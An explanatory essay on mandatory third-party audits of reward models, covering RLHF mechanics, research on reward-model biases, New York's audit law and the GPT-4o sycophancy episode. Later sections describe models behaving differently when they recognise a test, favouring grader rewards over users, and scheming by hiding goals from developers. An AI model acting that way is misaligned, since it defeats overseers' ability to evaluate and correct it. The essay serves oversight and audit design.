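# Should reward models used in frontier AI training face mandatory third-party audits of what they reward?

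## What reward models do, and what an attribute audit would test

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an AI system's answer, then gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the system so that its later answers score higher, so whatever earns a high score tends to become more common in the finished product. If the scores favour flattery, long answers or one side in politics, the finished system will probably favour them too, whether or not its developer meant it to.

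An attribute audit tests how much a reward model's scores depend on features like these. A law mandating such audits would require the companies building the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to give outside auditors access to their reward models. Chatbot users never interact with the reward model directly, so judging such a law requires some knowledge of how the training works.

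### How a reward model learns its scores

A language model is first trained to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the name George W. Bush, followed by rambling text about governors, senators and internet gambling law.

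To turn such a model into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert outlines in three steps. First, they train the model on example questions and answers until it can follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data, which records which of two answers a person or an AI judged better, and use it to train a reward model. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so a prompt with nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

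A reward model is a converted language model. Engineers add a small final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) documented in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps leanings from the language model it started as, so what it favours doesn't depend on the preference data alone.

Most reward models learn through the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

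P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training compares these predictions with the judges' choices and applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31 if the judge preferred A and 1.31 if the judge preferred B, and a larger penalty leads to a larger correction to the model. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reproduce the judges' choices, including any habits the judges did not know they had.

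The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. An auditor who wants to learn what a reward model favours therefore has to compare scores.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the language model learns to give odd answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift from the score, and they choose how strong that penalty is. Drift measures how far the language model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values.

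According to Christian and colleagues, if the training worked perfectly, the trained model's chance of giving a particular answer to a prompt would equal the starting model's chance multiplied by e^(k × score), rescaled so that the chances add up to one. The weaker the drift penalty, the larger k is. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to give a blunt answer and a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering one a point higher. Training would make the flattering answer about 2.7 times as likely as the blunt one if k were 1, and about 20 times as likely if k were 3.

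The reward model is identical in both cases. The effect of a bias in its scores depends partly on a setting outside the reward model and partly on what the starting model was likely to write, since multiplying a near-zero probability leaves it near zero. Real training only approximates this ideal, but these factors still affect the result in the same direction.

### The graders of 2026

The classic reward model is now one of several components, or "graders," that can supply a training score.

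The learned reward models just described are the oldest kind in RLHF. There are also specialised models for reasoning, including outcome reward models, which estimate whether an answer will be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the working.

A second kind of reward model is a general language model given written instructions for judging answers. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge may not follow these instructions. An attribute audit would test whether it does, for instance by padding an answer without improving it and seeing whether the score changes.

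The instructions are often a rubric, a list of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert prints a rubric with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, ranging from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to engaging language. Another language model usually writes a separate rubric for each prompt, so there may be no single document where an auditor could read what the developer rewards. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses general principles instead. A language model uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and its picks become preference data for a classic reward model.

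The third kind of grader is a program that checks answers, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against test cases. These are probably mostly the least worrying graders for an auditor. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on training with faulty rewards, points out that being able to verify an answer does not determine what to reward or by how much. A developer may also add points for style, consistency or length.

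Recent technical reports show how developers combine these. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun used verifiers for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, it used a language model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates the probability that the new answer is better. The verifiers were also partly language models, which did 2% better on average than a rule-based checker on science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, stopped using conventional reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, the model in training uses rubrics to grade answers itself, and training improves both its judging and its answering. Lambert notes that language-model judges have tended to score below trained reward models on tests of grading accuracy, so other developers may well keep using conventional reward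 models. But a statute that covered only "reward models" in the narrow sense would already miss a leading system.

A single product can also involve several graders. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, each with its own prompts and reward signals, then trained a final model to imitate them. Lambert puts the number of specialists at more than ten for DeepSeek-V4 and at nine for Kimi K3, a competing model.

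### What developers disclose about them

DeepSeek and StepFun publish the design of their graders. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that rubrics guide the scoring and that the company penalised length differently for each of the model's three levels of reasoning effort, but its description of the grader names none of the criteria. These details show what kind of system an auditor would examine, but not what it favours.

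American developers write mainly about the finished system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model, opens with a summary of tests of the trained model. One test found it slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, but the result does not show whether a reward caused the shift, or which one. Anthropic wrote that it trained two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on "a proprietary mix" of internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The contents list of the card for Claude Opus 5 places training data and process, crowd workers, and usage policy all on page 10.

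OpenAI published research in 2026 on rewarding traits such as truthfulness, with good results on several tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat the work in *Beneficial Trait RL*, and wrote that the details of OpenAI's training environments and data are unknown. They made their own data and reproduced the core finding on one open OpenAI model, with much weaker effects on others. Imitating a reward in this way does not let outsiders inspect the one the company used. Lambert says that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Researchers who want to examine reward models mostly use ones that anyone can download, as Christian and colleagues did with ten.

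### Attributes of answers and attributes of people

"Attribute" covers two different things in this debate, and they call for different tests.

An attribute of an answer is a describable feature of its text, such as its length, tone, political slant, or use of a particular word. The cleanest test uses a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in that attribute. For example, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed, submits an answer with and without an opening compliment, and records the difference in score, called the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 in favour of the compliment would mean a predicted 57% chance that the flattering version is preferred to the other.

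OpenAI has carried out something close to this on itself, after its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often in late 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Staff compared answers to the same problem with and without the creature words, and the signal scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. These were not strict counterfactual pairs, since two answers to the same problem also differ in other ways. Usage data were consistent with the finding, however, as the Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet as goblin mentions increased there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Goblin mentions are harmless,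 but a habit of agreeing with the user, if rewarded in one setting, could presumably spread to others in the same way.

Attributes of people, such as race, sex and dialect, describe whoever appears in the prompt, usually the person asking. To test their effect, the auditor keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt, for example by rewriting a question in another dialect without changing its meaning.

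Interpreting the resulting gap takes more care, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Imagine that a detailed answer scores 2 and a simplified one scores 1 when the question is in standard English. In dialect, the detailed answer scores only 1. If the simplified answer has fallen too, from 1 to 0, the detailed answer is still ahead by a point and training pushes the system exactly as before. If the simplified answer has instead risen to 2, training will push the system to talk down to speakers of the dialect. The reward gap on the detailed answer is one point either way. An audit that measured only this gap could not tell a harmless shift from a damaging one, so it has to ask whether the *preferred* answer changes with the person. (The harmless shift stops being harmless if a developer also uses the scores to pick training examples across many prompts, because dialect questions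 would then drop out.)

Dependence on an attribute is also not a defect in itself. StepFun built a length penalty into its grader to stop answers from growing without limit. An accurate audit would find that the grader responds to length, but someone would still have to decide which dependencies are unacceptable.

### Evaluations, audits and who carries them out

An evaluation measures what a system does, for any purpose. Much of what AI companies publish before a release is evaluation in this sense. An audit is an evaluation with stated criteria and a set procedure, meant for people who did not carry it out but need to rely on the result.

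Who examines the system matters as much as how they do it. In a first-party examination, the developer tests its own system, as OpenAI did with the goblins. A second-party examiner has dealings with the developer and its own stake in the result, such as a company that tests a model before buying it to build products on. A third-party auditor neither built the system nor uses it, and has no other financial stake in the result.

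Actual arrangements rarely fit the definitions neatly. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. It had access to the model's programming interface and some information that Anthropic supplied. METR's role and the lack of payment make it a third party, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. The examination concerned the trained model and its ability to do AI research. This kind of access would not have let METR test directly whether the graders used to train the model favour flattery.

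### New York City's audit law

The nearest working precedent for compulsory algorithm audits is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law makes employers, not the software's vendor, responsible for the audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a notice from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, gives 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement.

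The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Some hiring tools score candidates without selecting any, which makes them more like a reward model. For these tools, the city's rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the city's example, a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" puts 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The calculation does not account for how far above the median they score.

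The four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure may be disadvantaging a group. The women in the first example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, and would fall below the threshold if 39 were selected. In small groups, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In another of the City of New York's examples, the tool selected 7 out of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

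Local Law 144 adopts the ratio but sets no threshold. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action on the results, although federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply. In the "culture fit" example, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and the law would allow an employer with that result to publish it and keep using the tool.

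## What existing tests show that reward models favour

Mandatory audits make sense only if reward models have leanings worth finding. Researchers have found many, mostly in models that anyone can download, and few of these leanings appear to be intended by developers. Many of the tested models rank high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Models that score equally well on it can still differ sharply in what they favour.

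### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, including whole words, word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. There were about 128,000 possible answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

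Two of the ten models came from one developer and were trained on the same preference data. "LOVE" scored highest in the one built on Gemma, and "freedom" scored highest in the one built on Llama. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference predicts a 75% chance that a judge would prefer "freedom" to "love".

The lowest-scoring words are more troubling. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks". The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the entire vocabulary, just below "jihadists".

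Few people would name an ethnic or sexual minority as the greatest thing ever, so a low score is hard to interpret without a human ranking for comparison. The researchers took one from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and averaged 6,591st across the reward models. "Universe" came first in the human ranking and averaged 320th across the models. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. A typical reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the volunteers did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two reward models typically agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

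The volunteers are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a drop of more than 6,000 places. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content caused the drop. Names of minority groups often appear in the offensive answers that judges reject, so a reward model may learn to give low scores to the names themselves. When the researchers searched for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, the word "Jews" appeared in the results both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. That pattern looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group than hostility to it, but such a penalty could still teach an assistant to leave the group out of its answers.

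Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After a correction for how positive the words were, the effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever, but in only two when it was about the best. A language model learns word frequency in its first stage of training, before it sees any preference data.

### Values inherited from the base model

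In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested whether the contrast between love and freedom was specific to two models or a general effect of the base model, the language model from which a developer builds a reward model. They used a dictionary compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Ten open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

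For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values) of 0.40 to 0.43, which researchers usually call small to medium. If the ranks followed bell curves, a rank drawn at random from the family that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. The difference is clearer among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

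Ten models from five developers are a small sample, and the developers' methods differed, so the paper examines the base models directly. The earlier formula for ideal training, with its multiplier e^(k × score), can also be used in reverse to calculate the scores that would turn any language model into another.

implied score = (1/k) × log(probability in second model / probability in first model) + a constant

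The log ratio of the two models' probabilities gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. They then used it to estimate the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest implied score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

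The strongest evidence comes from reward models trained for the study, starting from a Llama model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a Gemma model with two billion. Both received the same preference data and the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early on, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

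The researchers repeated the experiment with a second dataset, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned further towards communion than those built on Gemma and still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another developer still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

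An auditor who examined only the preference data would miss these inherited leanings. The experiments do not address whether a mild preference for "freedom" over "love" harms anyone, but they show how other leanings, including ones that matter more, could enter a reward model.

### Length, flattery and political slant

One-word answers make exhaustive testing possible, but users mostly read paragraphs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the best available. Biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite years of work on removing them. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether their style resembled that of particular language models. A simple correction inside the reward model, which needed few labelled examples, reduced some of these biases without making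 the model a worse judge, but it did not work on others. This difference matters to lawmakers because a developer has little excuse for leaving an easily corrected bias in place once an audit has found it.

Political slant is harder to judge, partly because the evidence is older. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in larger models, though the three also differed in their training data.

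Preference data mixes many aims, so the researchers next trained their own reward models to reward only truth. They used three sizes of a base model called Pythia and four datasets of true and false statements, on subjects from school science to facts in Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found. Eleven of the twelve resulting reward models still leaned left. One possible explanation was that false statements and right-leaning ones might share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". The researchers tested this with a crude model that could see only short runs of words, and found some support for it in one dataset and little in the other three. They did not settle on a cause, but inheritance from the base model is an obvious candidate, given the later experiments with Llama and Gemma.

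The slant also varied by topic. In the paper's regression for the three existing models, the left-leaning statement scored about 1.4 points higher on climate change, while the right-leaning one scored about 0.1 higher on taxation. Averages across models with different scoring scales are rough, but the models trained on truth also favoured the right-leaning statement on taxation. A single figure for political bias would hide this variation. The climate result is also hard to interpret, because two statements on climate policy can differ in accuracy as well as in politics, so a reward model that favours accurate statements may appear partisan.

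These models are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the statements came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was superseded long ago. The result about truth seems most likely to last: removing overt politics from the training data does not guarantee politically neutral scores.

### Whose opinions the scores match

Another way to look for slant is to compare a reward model's scores with people's answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models, mainly with 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US opinion. Elle had each model score every answer option and converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. A scale from 0 to 1 measured how closely these percentages matched a group's actual answers.

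How well a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. In a second dataset, of people from many countries who had rated conversations with AI systems, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the seven models tended to rank groups similarly by how well they matched each one, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most closely on the order of income groups (0.91) and hardly at all on that of citizens and non-citizens (0.05). They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

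This result does not strictly conflict with the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found, but it is surprising, especially as both studies included UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project. A model can score left-leaning slogans above right-leaning ones and still distribute its scores across survey options much as Southern respondents distribute their answers. Elle's measure also depends on how far apart a model's scores are. A model that gives every option nearly the same score will resemble an evenly divided public, and so match any group whose members disagree with each other. Two competent auditors could therefore report opposite political leanings for the same reward model, depending on which test they chose.

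Elle also tested for stereotypes, with less consistent results. A question in one dataset describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Without further details, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model never scored that kind of answer highest in the dataset, while another tended to score it highest even when the text settled the question. In a second dataset, UltraRM scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites for every group tested, and several other models showed no clear preference.

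Finally, Elle tried to steer the models' scores towards a group's opinions by adding a description of a person from that group, such as their sex or age, to the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the description. A developer probably can't correct the opinions a reward model favours with a sentence of instruction, at least not in models of this generation. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024.

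### Dialect

The tests so far concern what an answer contains. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) instead examined how people write. They compared 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, and on what they call White Mainstream English.

One study tested 17 reward models on 1,843 cases from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Software then rewrote all three texts in African American Language, using fixed rules of grammar and spelling. All 17 models scored the better answer higher less often on the rewritten cases. The drop ranged from one to seven percentage points, averaged four, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored the refusal higher when the question was in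 mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a number higher when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

This is a better test than a plain reward gap because it shows that the preferred answer changed with the dialect. However, the software rewrote the answers as well as the questions, whereas a real assistant would probably reply to most AAL speakers in mainstream English. The four-point drop therefore combines the reward model's difficulty with AAL questions and its difficulty with AAL answers.

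In the same paper, all 17 reward models scored AAL text lower on the machine-rewritten pairs, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly posts from Twitter, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured AAL and two showed no significant preference. Neither set is a clean test. The human-written texts had no prompts and looked little like an assistant's answers. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, AAL-speaking students rated the machine-rewritten text 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. Some of the apparent prejudice against AAL may therefore be a preference for less awkward text.

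Every model also scored a mainstream reply above an AAL one when the prompt was in AAL. This may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAL than when it used standard English. The accuracy drop is the best-supported finding, but even that needs repeating with prompts written by people.

### Race and sex

The most direct test of how a reward model responds to the person asking is in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2026). The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. They used pairs for which that detail should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward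 model with eight billion parameters, then scored each answer under both versions of its prompt.

A positive figure in the table means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

| | Race (white minus black) | Sex (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward gap | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring direction | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
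| Average gap for answers written to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average gap for answers written to the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The first row matters less than the last two, though it would get the most attention in an audit report. A constant bonus of 0.24 for white or male prompts is the harmless kind of shift described earlier, and it cancels out in the training method used in this experiment.

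The difference between the last two rows does not cancel out. If an answer written for a white user and one written for a black user have the same average score across both prompts, the first scores 0.09 points higher under the white prompt and the second scores 0.09 points higher under the black prompt. For sex, the gap is 0.15 points. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into predicted preferences of 52% and 54%, which are close to even. But the preferred answer changes with the person described, so the reward model slightly favours different answers for different people in cases where the answers should match.

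Small differences in reward can add up over a training run. When Demir and colleagues trained a language model against this reward model, its answers became more helpful, but its treatment of the groups diverged. Four modified training methods slowed the divergence but did not prevent it.

The experiment covers only one reward model, two races and two sexes, and it states the attribute outright instead of hinting at it through a name or wording. It also leaves out answers containing words such as "she" or "father" that would have needed changing between versions. Those answers may be the ones most tailored to the reader, so the figures could understate the effect.

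### How far open models stand for frontier ones

Nearly all of these measurements come from open reward models, several of which are old or small. The two studies by Christian and colleagues tested models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and some of the models that Elle and Fulay's group tested date from 2023. When the first Christian study appeared in 2025, no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. None of the studies examined language models that grade with rubrics, which some leading developers now use.

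Frontier graders may not be better. Their developers have more preference data, and more data did narrow the inherited gap, but model size may have the opposite effect. The contrast between Llama and Gemma grew with the size of the base model, and the leftward lean that Fulay and colleagues measured usually grew with size too. If a model grades its own answers during training, as DeepSeek-V4 does, its existing leanings presumably shape the grading directly.

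The studies show that these problems can occur with ordinary methods and in models that score well on the standard leaderboard. They do not show how large the problems are in frontier training, and further work on downloadable models cannot settle that. The public evidence about frontier training consists mainly of what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI's goblin investigation was one such account. The other well-known one concerns flattery, which had more serious consequences.

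### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

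OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

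If that account is right, the problem came from what OpenAI added and the balance between the signals, so an attribute audit of the primary reward signal alone might well have found that it discouraged flattery and passed it. OpenAI has not published the weights or any measurement of how strongly each signal rewarded flattery, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

OpenAI's own checks did not stop the release. Its standard behaviour evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

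By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block future launches over behavioural problems even when trial results looked good. These tests examine the finished model. The company did not promise to test the reward signals themselves for flattery or to let outsiders do so.

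## Whether to audit the reward model or the finished system

The new tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode covered only its finished models. Anyone drafting an audit law also has to decide first what auditors will test. They could test the reward model, or only the trained model that people use. The law could also cover the whole training run, including its data, its graders and the versions of the model saved during training.

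An audit of the reward model and an audit of the finished system can reach different results. The finished system may flatter users even though its reward model is neutral towards flattery, or may never flatter them even though its reward model favours it.

### The case for looking upstream

A reward model is cheap to question. It returns a number, whereas a trained model gives a different answer each time, and someone then has to classify it. Suppose a reward model scores a flattering answer 0.3 points above a blunt one, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Two queries reveal the gap. If k is 1 in the formula for ideal training, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to about 57%. To detect that rise in the model itself, an auditor would need about 700 answers from before training and another 700 from after it, all to the same prompt. (This assumes a 5% risk of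 a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change.)

The auditor can also score answers that the trained model would almost never give. Christian, Kirk and colleagues scored whole vocabularies and found "homosexuals" near the bottom of one. To detect the same problem, someone who read only the trained model's answers would have to notice that the word was missing where it belonged.

Developers usually train a reward model before using it, so an auditor could also report a leaning before it has shaped any answers. This does not hold for a system like DeepSeek-V4, whose grader changes along with the model during training. Testing the reward model also helps explain results such as the slight gain in political even-handedness that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring the graders' reward gaps on political answers would at least narrow the possible causes.

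Finished models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists this "evaluation awareness" in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) as one of three main limits of testing only the final version. Its joint work with OpenAI, summarised in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that recognised a sycophancy test, for example, might be blunt only during the test. A conventional reward model does not have this problem, because it gives the same text the same score whoever submits it. A general language model that grades with a rubric is less dependable here, because signs of a test might affect its judgements too.

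The same joint work found that, as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. If that tendency is widespread, what graders reward matters more the longer training lasts.

### The case for testing the trained model

If a reward model favours flattery but the developer trains the flattery out of the system before release, no user is worse off. A law that made the flaw in the reward model an offence would still punish the developer.

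Frontier training also combines several graders, and changing their weights can reverse which answers it favors even if the graders themselves stay the same. For example, a main grader might score a flattering answer 0.5 points below a blunt one, while a signal from user ratings scores it 0.8 points above. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering answer is 0.11 points behind. With equal weights, it is 0.15 points ahead. An auditor who measured both graders perfectly would still need the weights to know which answer training will favor. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes a shift of this kind.

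An audit of the combined score would settle that example, but not every training process has a combined score. DeepSeek trained its specialists separately, so no single number measures what the whole process rewarded.

Earlier stages of training may matter more than reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains the model to imitate example answers. The result surprised the team, which warned that it might not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini. If it holds more widely, and holds for attributes such as flattery, an audit confined to reward models would examine the less important stage. But developers may use graders to choose the example answers, in which case a grader's biases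 could also affect the model through SFT.

A reward model with no bias is weak evidence that the finished system has none. In the formula for ideal training, if the reward model scores flattering and non-flattering answers equally, training leaves the odds of flattery unchanged. A starting model that flatters in 80% of its answers would still do so in 80% of them after training. To remove the habit, the developer would need a reward model that penalises flattery, and an auditor who looked only for neutrality would count that penalty as a bias.

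### Apollo Research's training-run assessments

If auditing the reward model and the finished system is not enough, an auditor could examine the training that happens in between. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders routinely do this for frontier models. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal.

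The proposal concerns scheming, which Apollo defines as a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend and hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Tests of the final version can catch a schemer that misbehaves carelessly or whose reasoning people can follow. They fail when the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught and its reasoning is too obscure to show what it would do in other situations. Apollo thinks, with much uncertainty, that scheming would probably be easier to detect during training, before the model had learned to hide it.

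The least intrusive form of assessment is testing checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. The auditor needs no access to the training data. It can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, which Apollo says developers should try right away. Letting the auditor query the checkpoints directly is more useful because the auditor can follow up on an odd result.

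Data inspections also cover what went into the training. Apollo lists this material in rough order of increasing sensitivity: the example answers used in fine-tuning, then the reward models and the tasks on which the model trains, and finally the record of the model's attempts at those tasks. A checkpoint test might show that a model games its training in an artificial scenario, but only the data can show whether it did so on real training tasks and was rewarded for it. The data can also help distinguish a local fault, such as one broken reward model, from a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo worries that a developer's own staff will have an incentive to conclude that the fault was local and easy to fix.

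Apollo suggests starting by inspecting only a narrow slice of a run. The developer and the auditor would pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and the developer would share the training data from between them. This would work well for attributes such as flattery. If flattery rose sharply between two checkpoints, the auditor would know which graders and which examples to examine first.

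The last part of the proposal is a process review, which covers the developer's decisions. The developer keeps a log of what it noticed during training and how it responded, for example by repairing a grader and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, or by adding examples of better behaviour. Even if each repair is sensible, a developer that keeps fixing whatever problems its tests reveal is in effect training the model to pass those tests, and the model may improve more on them than it does in general. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable.

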